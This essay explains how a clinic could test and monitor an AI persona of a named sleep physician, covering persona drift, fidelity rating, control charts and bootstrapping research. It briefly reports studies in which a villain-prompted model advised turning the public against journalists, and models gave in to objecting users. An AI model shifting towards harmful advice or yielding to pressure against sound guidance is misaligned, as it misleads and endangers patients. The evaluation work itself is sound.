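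Du and colleagues also sorted the test items by the ability they required. Three abilities concern content (opinion, memory and reasoning) and three concern style (choice of words, tone and sentence structure). Models did best on opinion and choice of words, and worst on memory and tone. Since the best two and the worst two each include one content ability and one style ability, the results don't support the common suspicion that models learn people's style but not their views.

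However, the paper is inconsistent about this. Its conclusion lists the stability of opinions among the models' weaknesses, and its abstract names sentence structure rather than tone. An item about opinion also doesn't test opinion alone, because a model can find the right reply by recognising the person's vocabulary. To prevent this, the decoys would have to express different opinions in the same vocabulary and style.

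The comparison with people is also largely inconclusive. Three annotators tried 50 of the microblog items and averaged 64 per cent, against 60 per cent for GPT-5, a difference of only two items.

### Claiming a name and adopting its values

A persona that introduces itself as Vale can seem more faithful than it is. In June 2026 Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of tests that measures a model's claim to be somebody separately from changes in what it will do. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how firmly the model speaks as the character, including when the user asks it to stop. The other measures how far its answers to questions about values shift towards harm.

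Most of their personas were villains. When they set up GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter books, it gave his name whichever method they used, but its behaviour varied. Asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from sample answers about Voldemort's life refused to help, while the version with a full prompt advised turning the public against the journalists.

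| How the researchers created Voldemort | Identity score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers about his life | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Prompt giving only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Prompt telling the model to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The model prompted with only a name claimed to be Voldemort more firmly than the fine-tuned model, but its values shifted less than half as far. So the prompt "You are Dr Vale" might produce a convincing introduction followed by standard advice on insomnia. It may help to tell the model to answer every question as Vale would, though probably less than it did for Voldemort, whose values appear many times in the training data.

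These results come mostly from one model and one villain, with at most 32 samples per question. The wording of the tests mattered too. One measure of whether Voldemort would justify himself in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones.

Vale's clinic couldn't use the value score as it is, because the score counts only changes towards harm. A Marie Curie persona scored close to zero even when the model fully took on her identity, and a Vale persona would too, whether or not its advice matched Vale's. The staff would have to replace the questions about journalists with questions on which Vale's advice differs from the standard advice.

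### Telling two therapies apart

When therapy researchers test whether raters can tell treatments apart, the result can depend on the rating scale. In the large American depression trial of the 1980s, raters could reliably distinguish cognitive from interpersonal therapy on a scale that listed features specific to each. Ablon and Jones (2002), in *Validity of Controlled Clinical Trials of Psychotherapy*, applied their much broader method to transcripts from 64 of the patients, using 100 general statements to compare the sessions with each therapy's ideal. Leading therapists from each school supplied the ideals, and the judges rating the sessions didn't know which treatment they were reading.

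| Sessions | Resemblance to ideal cognitive therapy | Resemblance to ideal interpersonal therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Interpersonal therapy | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The figures are average correlations after a standard transformation. The interpersonal sessions resembled the interpersonal ideal more than the cognitive sessions did, so there was a real difference for the narrower scale to detect. But the interpersonal sessions resembled the cognitive ideal even more than they resembled the interpersonal one. Similarly, readers might easily tell Vale's persona from the plain model because the persona mentions dim lights, while most of its advice stayed closer to the standard advice than to Vale's.

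The difficulty of the comparison also matters. *Cognitive-behavioral therapy vs. light therapy for preventing winter depression recurrence* describes a plan for raters to distinguish group therapy from treatment with a bright lamp, which shouldn't be hard. Their scores were also meant to distinguish one therapy session from another, which is harder.

### A test with two sleep physicians

Suppose Vale has a colleague, Dr Lund, who mostly gives standard advice, and the clinic has built a persona of him too. The staff find 60 messages from patients that both physicians have answered independently, 30 with different advice and 30 with the same advice. Replies from their ordinary work are best, because an expert who knows that readers will compare her with a machine may write differently. One commenter on the Dennett results wondered whether Dennett had written differently for this reason.

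The staff then send the same messages to both personas and to the plain model, which is told only that it is a sleep physician. An editor rewrites all the replies in the same plain style, at similar lengths and without greetings or names. Five readers who know both physicians' work see the replies one at a time in random order. They say whether the advice is Vale's, Lund's or neither's, and underline the words that decided it. The staff don't ask them which replies came from a machine, because they would then look for signs of machine writing, such as dashes.

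The 30 messages on which the physicians agree are a check on the editing. Readers can't tell Vale from Lund by the advice in those replies, so if they can still tell whose reply it is, something in the writing identifies the physician.

On the 30 messages where the physicians differ, the majority verdicts might look like this:

| Source of the reply | Readers say Vale | Readers say Lund | Readers say neither |
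|---|---|---|---|
| Vale | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Lund | 3 | 23 | 4 |
| Vale's persona | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Lund's persona | 5 | 18 | 7 |
| Plain model | 5 | 17 | 8 |

Vale's persona improves more on the plain model than Lund's does, although Lund's gets more correct attributions, 18 against 15. Readers also attribute 17 of the plain model's replies to Lund, because he gives standard advice, so his persona adds only one correct attribution, while Vale's adds ten. Readers recognise 24 of Vale's real replies, so her persona closes 10 of a possible 19, or about half the gap between the plain model and Vale herself. The nine replies from her persona that readers attributed to Lund are worth reading first, since they probably show where it fell back on standard advice.

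Raters with the two manuals can then find out what the readers were responding to. A trial described in *Schema therapy versus cognitive behavioral therapy versus individual supportive therapy for depression* uses a single 13-item scale with four or five items from each of its three treatments. The clinic could build a similar scale from Vale's and Lund's unusual rules. Raters should score every reply on both physicians' items, as the protocol for *A comparison of emotion-focused therapy and cognitive-behavioural therapy* requires for its sessions. If raters used only Vale's items, a reply that recommends the dim light and also sets Lund's target of eight hours' sleep would score well. Only the combined scale would show that the reply mixes the two physicians' rules.

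Vale still has to read the replies that readers attributed to her. If the persona recommends the dim light to a patient who wakes up gasping, every reader may attribute the advice to Vale, even though she would never have given it to that patient.

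## Detecting drift during conversations and over time

The tests so far measure Vale's persona only on the day the staff run them. A persona that does well in March may give different advice in June, or by the twentieth message of a long conversation. Therapists change after training too, and psychologists have studied how and why.

### Therapist drift

In *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift* (2009), Glenn Waller described a common shift among cognitive behavioural therapists from "doing therapies" to "talking therapies". These therapists keep talking with the patient but leave out the tasks, especially those that require the patient to behave differently. In *Therapist drift redux* (2016), Waller and Turner call it drift when therapists have the training and resources to deliver a treatment but don't deliver it, or deliver it badly.

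Therapists often leave out exposure, in which patients face what they fear in planned steps. Patients view exposure more favourably than their therapists do, so they don't seem to be the obstacle. Waller and Turner attribute much of the problem to therapists' own anxiety. When a therapist calms a frightened patient or makes the next step easier, both feel better immediately, so they learn to avoid the hard part and the patient's problem continues. In an experiment Waller and Turner cite, clinicians who had learned more about the possible harms of exposure made it less demanding and calmed patients when they shouldn't have.

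Drift seems to be common among therapists. *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders* examined treatment for people who had been violent towards a partner and classed 40 per cent of sessions as showing high drift. Anxiety is one cause, and *Clinicians' Experiences of Delivering Cognitive Behaviour Therapy Ten (CBT‐T)* cites studies linking drift to therapists' age, experience, knowledge and theoretical orientation as well.

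Therapists are poor judges of their own drift, because most of them think they are better than average. Supervision helps, but supervisors can drift as well. They tend to rate their trainees' skill higher than independent judges do, and even higher than the trainees rate themselves. Having an independent rater review recordings avoids this problem. Waller and Turner say that such checks might have to continue throughout a therapist's career, which would be expensive. They suggest that clinics track how each therapist's patients fare and check adherence when results get worse. Vale's clinic can afford to check adherence all the time.

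### What carries over to models

A model doesn't get anxious or bored after thirty patients. If the clinic and the model's provider change nothing, each new conversation starts from the same instructions, so the model doesn't slowly decline as a therapist does over a career. But developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people like to be agreed with, so a patient who objects to Vale's advice may get the answer he wants, much as he might from an anxious therapist.

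A persona can also describe itself as more faithful than it is, roughly as therapists overrate themselves. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) had models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The models kept describing much the same symptoms when asked directly, but showed fewer of them in unscripted conversation. Asking Vale's persona what she thinks about dim lights therefore doesn't test what it tells a patient who lies awake.

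Models also drift for reasons that therapists don't. A long transcript can weaken the effect of the instructions that define the persona, and a software update can suddenly change the persona's advice to every patient.

Vale's persona can drift in four ways. It can become less faithful to her during a long conversation, under pressure from a user who wants a different answer, or after a change of model or prompt. It can also become less faithful because Vale has changed her mind and the persona still gives her old advice.

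### Long conversations

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be very happy. For each round, the researchers later replaced one copy's message with a test question and used simple code to check whether the reply followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 gradually stopped following its own instruction as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, although it had seen only that copy's messages.

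Li and colleagues suggest that drift happens because the model gives less attention to its instructions as the conversation goes on. When a model writes a word, it spreads its attention, a set of weights adding up to 1, over all the earlier text. The share going to the instructions stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped each time the other speaker added a message. To test this explanation, the researchers raised that share from *s* to *s* to the power *k*, with *k* between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, a share of a quarter becomes a half. The model then followed its instructions better, which supports the explanation, but it did worse on a test of general knowledge.

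Newer models still drift from their personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. After every four messages, the same four models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, without seeing the persona's instructions. The researchers also tried several ways of correcting the persona during the conversations.

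| Correction | Symptom score, first four messages | Symptom score, last four messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full persona description on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Instruction about the symptoms that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Leins and colleagues report that the targeted instruction slowed the decline by 87 per cent, but this figure covers only the period after the eighth message, when corrections began. This version lost eight points in all, about six of them before then, so Vale's staff should start correcting earlier. The model that wrote the targeted instructions also received the judges' scores for each symptom, and the same judges measured the result, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting the persona to the test.

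In other versions, the software corrected the persona only after the score had moved by one standard deviation, about 4.3 points. This worked no better overall than a fixed schedule and typically led to more corrections.

The fall from 27.5 to 7.6 probably exaggerates how much of the persona disappeared. A student who has complained about losing his homework may move on to another subject, and the judges then have no symptoms to rate. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* found little drift when scripted questions kept returning to relevant tasks. Vale's raters avoid this false decline by scoring only the items a message calls for.

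Asking the same question at different points in a conversation gives a fairer comparison, but each question can change the rest of the conversation. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, solved this by copying a conversation at several points, asking a question in each copy and then discarding the copy. They used a real programming session of 1,242 turns and compared each answer with one given after meaningless text of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language after the meaningless text, a model said it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python.

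After the real session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of how much they kept their usual assistant manner. The drop often appeared by the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily. Inserting a short reminder reversed it in nearly every model tested, though results with placebo reminders suggest that the interruption may matter more than the reminder's content.

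Some kinds of conversation may cause more drift than others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the internal activity of three open models to measure drift and found it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations stayed stable. That seems to conflict with Ding's results, but the two studies used different measures and Ding's sessions were far longer. Worried patients' messages about their sleep are more like therapy conversations than coding ones, so Vale's staff should run the copying test on conversations with patients.

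*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by turning each answer into a list of numbers, as retrieval does, and calculating its distance from the answer at the start. Vale's staff should compare the recommendations instead, because this measure could show large drift even if the persona had only rephrased her advice.

All these studies used invented characters or the model's default manner. Merrill and Srivastava come closer to Vale's case because they simulated meetings between personas of real officials. The fool rate for their fine-tuned Qwen personas changed by 9 percentage points between the first and last tenth of the meetings, and attribution accuracy changed by 8. But the models received only about the last 750 words of each meeting, so the study couldn't test whether a long transcript would outweigh the persona's instructions.

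### Consistent but unfaithful

A persona can be consistent throughout a conversation and still be wrong. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used three measures that separate the two problems:

prompt-to-line consistency = share of the persona's messages that fit its description

line-to-line consistency = share of its messages, after the first, that contradict none of its earlier ones

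question-and-answer consistency = share of test questions whose answer, judged from the conversation so far, matches the description

Small open models played patients, students and chat partners in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. As a chat partner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. Likewise, Vale's persona would never contradict itself if it told an older patient in every message to get out of bed.

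The researchers then trained the Llama model to score higher on prompt-to-line consistency. Scores rose by 59 per cent for chat partners, 38 per cent for patients and 21 per cent for students, and they stayed high in longer conversations. However, the same LLM judge was used for both training and final scoring, and people checked only ten of the new conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can also penalise a patient who has good reason to feel better. A persona trained this way might stick to Vale's usual advice even after a patient had given it a reason to change that advice.

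### Pressure from the user

Vale changes her advice when a patient tells her something relevant, and a faithful persona should too. So a test of whether the persona stands firm needs to include some conversations where it should change its advice. Sturgeon and colleagues found that historical personas often gave in to objections, but they didn't test the personas with relevant new information.

The staff could take 20 questions on which Vale's advice is unusual and continue each in three ways, using five scripted messages:

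- The patient objects without adding anything relevant. He says his sister's doctor disagrees, then that everybody does, and finally threatens to find another clinic.
- He adds a fact that would change Vale's advice, for example that he also wakes up gasping.
- He chats about something else and then repeats his original question.

Suppose the persona drops Vale's advice in 8 of the 20 arguments. If it also drops the advice in 7 of the 20 friendly chats, the length of the conversation is probably the main cause. If it drops the advice in only one friendly chat, the main cause is probably the arguing. The conversations with a new fact test for the opposite fault, which is repeating the first answer when the new fact should change it. A persona with this fault would pass the other two tests.

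The staff should also record which message changed the answer. Changing the answer after the first objection is worse than changing it after the fifth, since few patients will argue for that long.

### New software and new opinions

To detect changes caused by new software, the staff need a fixed set of questions, such as the ones they kept back from the builder. They put each question to the old and new versions in fresh conversations and compare the advice. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the staff should also run the old version twice. If its two runs differ on 4 of 60 questions and the new version differs from the old on 13, the update has probably changed the advice.

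The total score can hide such a change. An update might correct six answers about naps and introduce errors into six about apnoea, which would make the persona more dangerous without changing the score. Staff should read every answer that changed. They also need to repeat the test every month, even if they have changed nothing, because a provider can alter a model without changing its name.

None of this will show that Vale has changed her mind. If she becomes stricter about naps and tells nobody at the clinic, the persona will keep following the manual and raters will keep giving it high marks, even though its advice no longer matches hers. To detect such changes, she has to answer some of the fixed questions again, perhaps 15 every three months, which takes her 75 minutes each time.

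Since Vale repeats her own advice only 80 per cent of the time, about three of those 15 answers will differ even if her views haven't changed. When two answers differ, the staff should show her both and ask which she stands by. If she has changed her mind, they need to update the manual and the persona, and remove or label the old articles that retrieval might find. They should then rescore some recent replies under the new manual. Otherwise, if the next month's scores fall because the rules changed, they may mistake the fall for drift.

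### When the raters have changed

Rater drift can look like any of these problems. For this reason, Beidas and colleagues planned to monitor their raters' reliability throughout the study, not only at the end of training. Vale's staff already mix old replies into new batches, which also lets them estimate how much of a drop in scores comes from the raters.

Suppose raters judge 45 of 50 replies faithful to the expert in March. In June, they rate the same 50 again without knowing it and accept only 42. They also accept 41 of 50 new replies. Stricter rating accounts for three replies of the drop from 45 to 41, and the remaining one could easily be chance. Re-rating old replies can also show whether an update has changed how an LLM judge scores.

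The staff also need to decide how large a shift calls for retraining. Depp, Ehret and colleagues (2021) set a threshold in *A Brief Mobile-Augmented Suicide Prevention Intervention for People With Psychotic Disorders*, for a trial in which all patients have the same kind of therapy sessions and half also use a phone app. Raters who don't know which group a patient is in score a random quarter of the recordings. The researchers compare the two groups' CTS-Psy scores every three months, and a difference of more than half a standard deviation leads to retraining.

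That rule compares two groups of patients, but Vale's staff could use the same threshold to compare raters' scores from different months. If competence scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, they would retrain the raters when the average score for the same replies moved by more than 0.6. The threshold works less well for comparing different replies, because a gap of half a standard deviation would appear by chance about 11 per cent of the time with 20 replies from each month, and about 1 per cent of the time with 50.

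### A monitoring schedule

Nobody seems to have tested a complete monitoring scheme on a persona of a named expert. A reasonable one for Vale's clinic would combine these checks:

| When | Check | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| After every change, and monthly | Fixed questions in fresh conversations | Changes in the model or prompt |
| Weekly | 50 live replies, each from a different conversation | A general fall in adherence |
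| Monthly | Copied long conversations and scripted arguments | Drift with length or under pressure |
| Every three months | 50 old replies, rated again blind | Rater drift |
| Every three months | Vale answers 15 fixed questions again | Changes in her views |

The staff should take each week's replies from different conversations. A mistake early in a conversation often leads to others, so the staff learn less from ten replies to one patient than from ten replies to separate patients. Most conversations are short, so a simple random sample will contain few late replies. The staff could take half the sample from the fifth message onwards, as long as they use the same mix to set the baseline.

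### A control chart for 50 answers a week

Even if the persona doesn't change, its weekly score will go up and down. A control chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, shows how large a fall has to be before it deserves attention. The usual lower limit is three standard errors below the baseline:

lower limit = p − 3 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

Suppose the staff call a reply adherent if it scores no zeros and contains nothing forbidden, and 90 per cent of replies met that standard during a stable period. With 50 replies a week, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. The lower limit, three standard errors below 90 per cent, is about 77 per cent, or 38.6 replies. The staff therefore hold a review if 38 or fewer replies in a week are adherent.

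The baseline needs more than a couple of weeks' data. With only 100 replies, its margin of error would be about 6 points, and the lower limit could be badly wrong. An upper limit wouldn't be useful, because it would be above 100 per cent. But a persona with 90 per cent adherence would get 50 out of 50 only about once in 200 weeks, so a perfect score is a good reason to check whether the raters have become lenient.

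This chart rarely raises a false alarm, but it is slow to detect moderate drift:

| True adherence | Chance of a review in any one week | Average wait for a review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no drift) | 0.3% | 6 years |
| 85% | 6% | 16 weeks |
| 80% | 29% | 3.5 weeks |
| 70% | 86% | Just over a week |

If adherence fell to 80 per cent, twice as many replies would break Vale's rules, yet there would be a one-in-four chance of no alarm for four weeks. Pooling four weeks' results makes such a drop easier to detect. With 200 replies, the lower limit rises to about 84 per cent, and 167 or fewer adherent replies trigger a review. This check would detect a fall to 80 per cent about 91 per cent of the time, but would still usually miss a fall to 85 per cent.

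The chart is even worse at detecting when the persona drops one of Vale's unusual rules. Suppose the persona stops recommending the dim light, the advice Vale is best known for, and that item applies to four of the 50 replies each week. If the persona still gets 90 per cent of the other replies right, the chance of an alarm in any one week is 8 per cent, so the staff would wait about 12 weeks on average for one.

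They can keep a separate record of every live reply to which such a rule applies. If the persona normally follows the rule 90 per cent of the time, the chance that any given three replies in a row all break it is one in a thousand. Three failures in a row should prompt a review, and if the persona had dropped the rule completely, those failures would appear within days. A missed case of possible apnoea needs attention the same day, whatever the charts show.

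When a chart signals possible drift, the staff should first have some old replies rated again, since that takes an afternoon and may show that the persona hasn't changed. Next they can rerun the fixed questions to see whether the failures come mostly from long conversations or from arguments. If an update caused the fall, the quickest remedy is to go back to the last version that passed, provided the staff kept its prompt and the provider still offers the old model.

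## Whether faithful advice is good advice

Vale's persona could pass every check on that schedule without helping anyone sleep, because the checks compare its advice with Vale's and a perfect imitation would repeat all her mistakes. Therapy researchers have spent decades studying a related question: whether patients do better when therapists follow the manual closely or when they apply it with skill.

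### Fidelity and recovery

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled the results of 36 studies. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. The results varied more between studies than chance would explain, so fidelity may matter in some treatments despite the low averages.

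Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, reviewed 62 studies. They added a third category, integrity, for studies that measured fidelity as a whole. They also ran a separate analysis of the studies that allowed for differences between therapists. This matters because a warm therapist may get good results and also happen to use the manual well, and in a simple correlation the effect of her warmth would look like an effect of the manual. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome*, pooled 35 studies of younger patients. The table gives the correlations with outcome and their 95 per cent intervals.

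| Measure | Adults | Adults, allowing for differences between therapists | Children and adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.13) |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43) | 0.06 (−0.07 to 0.19) |

Suppose that half of all patients recover and half have one of the more skilful therapists. A correlation of 0.17 would then mean that 58.5 per cent of patients recover with the more skilful therapists and 41.5 per cent with the others. For adherence in children, the split would be about 55 to 45. Fluckiger, Wampold and Horvath (2018) pooled 295 studies of the alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient, and found a correlation with outcome of 0.28 (0.26 to 0.30), which would give a split of 64 to 36.

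Integrity is the measure closest to a persona's overall fidelity, and the only one with a significant result in both adult columns. But each result comes from three studies, with 538 and 405 patients respectively, and the studies defined integrity differently. Some measured whether the treatment differed from rival treatments, while others only combined adherence and competence. The result for children's adherence is also fragile. Collyer and colleagues calculated that correcting for a moderate bias towards publishing positive results would lower it to 0.07, and correcting for a severe bias would make it negative.

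### Why the correlations are so small

Perhaps following a treatment manual matters very little. *Treatment adherence: the importance of therapist flexibility in relation to therapy outcomes* quotes Zac Imel and Bruce Wampold's argument that if an ingredient is critical to a treatment's success, therapists who adhere more closely should get better results. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training and Practice*, cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in outcomes between treatments with and without a manual.

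The studies may also contain too little variation in competence to show an effect. Therapists in trials receive training and supervision, and their recordings are checked, so few do very badly. If the correlation between competence and outcome were 0.30 in ordinary clinics, and a trial halved the spread of competence, the correlation in the trial would be only about 0.16. There may also be a threshold. Collyer and colleagues cite a review suggesting that once therapists deliver 60 to 80 per cent of a programme, delivering more doesn't necessarily help. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation and guided self-help* cites a study that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome, although the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst.

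Therapists may also depart from the manual when a patient is difficult. Suppose a therapist follows it with 80 straightforward patients, of whom 60 recover, and departs from it with 20 difficult ones, of whom 8 recover. The recovery rate is 75 per cent with the manual and 40 per cent without it. If only four of the difficult patients would have recovered under the manual, departing from it doubled the number of recoveries among them, yet the departures look like failures. This pattern would make adherence look more useful than it is, so it can't by itself explain a correlation near zero. But adherence may help some patients and harm others, so that the effects cancel out. Collyer and colleagues cite a study in which closer adherence went with worse outcomes for patients with low motivation and made no difference for motivated ones.

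Finally, the scales may be too unreliable. Measurement error shrinks a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fidelity score × reliability of outcome score)

Roth and colleagues found a single-rater reliability of 0.42. If the outcome's reliability is 0.8, the square root of the product of the two is 0.58. Dividing by 0.58 would substantially raise the adult correlation for competence, from 0.17 to 0.29, but would raise the correlation for adherence only from 0.06 to 0.10.

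There is a reasonable case that these studies understate the value of competence. The case that they understate the value of adherence is weaker, and depends mostly on the argument that trials include too few bad therapists.

### When competence did predict recovery

Ginzburg and colleagues found a much stronger result in a trial of cognitive therapy for social anxiety. Five raters scored two sessions from each of 34 patients, and other assessors, who didn't know which patients had received treatment, judged how much each had improved. Competence predicted both overall improvement (coefficient 0.79) and the change in social anxiety (0.59), where 0 would mean no relationship. Adherence did not significantly predict either (0.02 and 0.09).

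The competence scale was designed for this treatment, which may be why it worked so well. Six of its 16 items were significantly related to improvement, and four of those described skills specific to the treatment, such as choosing a suitable strategy for changing a patient's beliefs about social situations. The other two covered pacing and interpersonal effectiveness.

Ginzburg and colleagues suggest that adherence didn't predict anything partly because it hardly varied. But its standard deviation was 0.85, compared with 0.52 for competence on the same 0-to-6 scale. This comparison is rough because the competence score averages 16 items, which narrows its spread. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because the study had only 34 patients and ten therapists. A cooperative patient can also make a therapist look skilful, although the raters' scores for patient difficulty didn't predict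 outcome here.

This gives Vale's staff a reason to take the competence score at least as seriously as the adherence score. The reply that told a patient to carry on reading her thriller had perfect adherence. The persona's position is also worse than a therapist's, because a therapy manual usually describes a treatment that has already helped patients in a trial, whereas Vale's manual describes only what she does.

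On the other hand, for questions where both kinds of advice are acceptable, the clinic could randomly assign consenting patients to Vale's advice or the standard advice, delivered by the same software. Therapy researchers can't run an equivalent experiment, because it would be unethical to tell half of a group of therapists to do their job badly. The clinic would need about 350 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 60 to 70 per cent.

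### Models that outperform their experts

A persona that disagrees with its expert may be right. Psychologists found an unexpected reason for this when they built simple formulas to imitate experts, a technique called judgemental bootstrapping.

In *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated a formula that weighted the 11 scores to reproduce that person's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' real diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses.

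The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas had 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

The formulas won because they gave the same answer to the same profile every time, while the psychologists got tired, bored or distracted. An equation shows how this works:

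expert's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

formula's accuracy = G × E

E measures how well the best possible formula predicts the diagnoses, and it was 0.46. G measures how closely the expert's formula agrees with that best one, and it averaged 0.68. Their product, 0.31, is how well the expert's formula predicts the diagnoses. S measures how closely the expert's ratings follow the expert's own formula. It averaged 0.77, which lowers 0.31 to 0.24. The last term adds back about 0.05, because some of the expert's departures from the formula help predict the diagnoses (C averaged 0.08). The formula therefore leaves out some of the expert's insight along with the inconsistency, and it predicts better than the expert only if the inconsistency lowered accuracy more than the insight raised it.

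The formula also repeats any mistake the expert makes consistently. The best possible formula reached 0.46, far above the average imitation's 0.31, mostly because the psychologists weighted some scores wrongly, which imitating them couldn't fix.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a similar result from his 1971 study of graduate admissions in psychology. An admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, though this figure comes from only 23 students. A formula imitating the committee reached 0.25, but standardising the applicants' test scores, grades and college selectivity and adding them up gave 0.48. Even random weights averaged 0.39, as long as they counted each item in the applicant's favour.

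The imitation of the committee did better than the committee itself, even though it hadn't captured any special wisdom. Across five such studies, random weights did about as well on average as weights taken from the experts. Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had noted did.

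The benefit is also smaller for experts than for novices. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 52 judgement tasks, and formulas beat the people they imitated on 42 of them. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13). It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10 for experts. An analysis of fewer tasks that corrected for measurement error put the overall gain at 0.23, so the size of the overall gain is unsettled.

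### What to do with a persona's improvements

A language model is a much less tidy imitation than Goldberg's formulas, but it doesn't get tired at the end of a clinic. Suppose Vale answers one patient's question about bedtimes three times. Twice she asks for a sleep diary first, as her manual requires, but late one Friday she just tells him to go to bed later. If the persona asks for the diary, it follows her method rather than her Friday answer, and she would probably consider that an improvement.

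Other departures look similar but are mistakes. A persona that told a man of 30 to stay in bed would apply Vale's usual rule more consistently than she does, but it would be wrong about her, because she makes an exception for younger patients. Only Vale can say whether her answer was a slip or an exception, so the staff should keep a list of the replies in which the persona departed from her and ask her about them.

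The persona shouldn't hide these departures from patients either. A patient who reads advice under Vale's name will assume it is what she would say, and may see her on Thursday and hear the opposite. If the builder knows the software has changed her advice, the reply should give both her usual recommendation and the clinic's change. Undisclosed corrections would also make improvements impossible to distinguish from ordinary failures, because a persona that had slipped back to the standard advice would look exactly like one that had corrected her.

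If accuracy were the only aim, imitating one expert might be the wrong approach. In Goldberg's study, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or formula. A formula imitating that average did no better, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency in the ratings. Vale's clinic might likewise give better advice by combining the advice of six sleep physicians, though it would no longer have a persona of Vale.

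### Telling a model that it is an expert

In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts telling a model it was a world-class expert in a field such as physics or law made it more accurate, as builders sometimes assume. They gave six models 198 very difficult science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and ran every question 25 times with each prompt.

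On the science questions, no expert prompt reliably did better than using no persona, even when the expert's field matched the question. On the other set of questions, five of the six models showed no significant improvement from any expert prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. For example, it gained 8.9 percentage points when told to be an engineering expert. But the closely related Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't gain from these prompts. Its only significant gain on the science questions came from a prompt telling it to be a young child, which suggests that such isolated results are quirks.

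These were all older models, and each question had one right answer. The tests show that naming a field doesn't reliably give a model new knowledge or help it use the knowledge it has. They included no named people and no documents, so they don't show that a persona of a named person is useless. A persona that retrieves Vale's unpublished case notes, for example, has information that the plain model lacks.

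Imitating Vale faithfully improves accuracy only if she is right more often than her colleagues on the questions where they disagree. She agrees with the standard advice on 45 of the 60 test questions, so on those a perfectly faithful persona is exactly as accurate as her colleagues. If she is right about nine of the other 15 and her colleagues are right about six, her persona would give three more correct answers than a model that always gave the standard advice. If those numbers were reversed, it would give three fewer.

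When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 11 of every 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Those refusals were failures on a science test, but if a patient asks Vale's persona about chest pain, it would be right to refuse and send him to someone else.

### When the expert is wrong

Suppose Vale tells older patients that a sedating antihistamine from the pharmacy is harmless for an occasional bad night. She is wrong. Geriatricians advise people over 65 to avoid these drugs because they can cause confusion and falls. Vale worries about falls too, which is why she tells patients to stay in bed. Now suppose a 72-year-old woman asks the persona what she can take to help her sleep.

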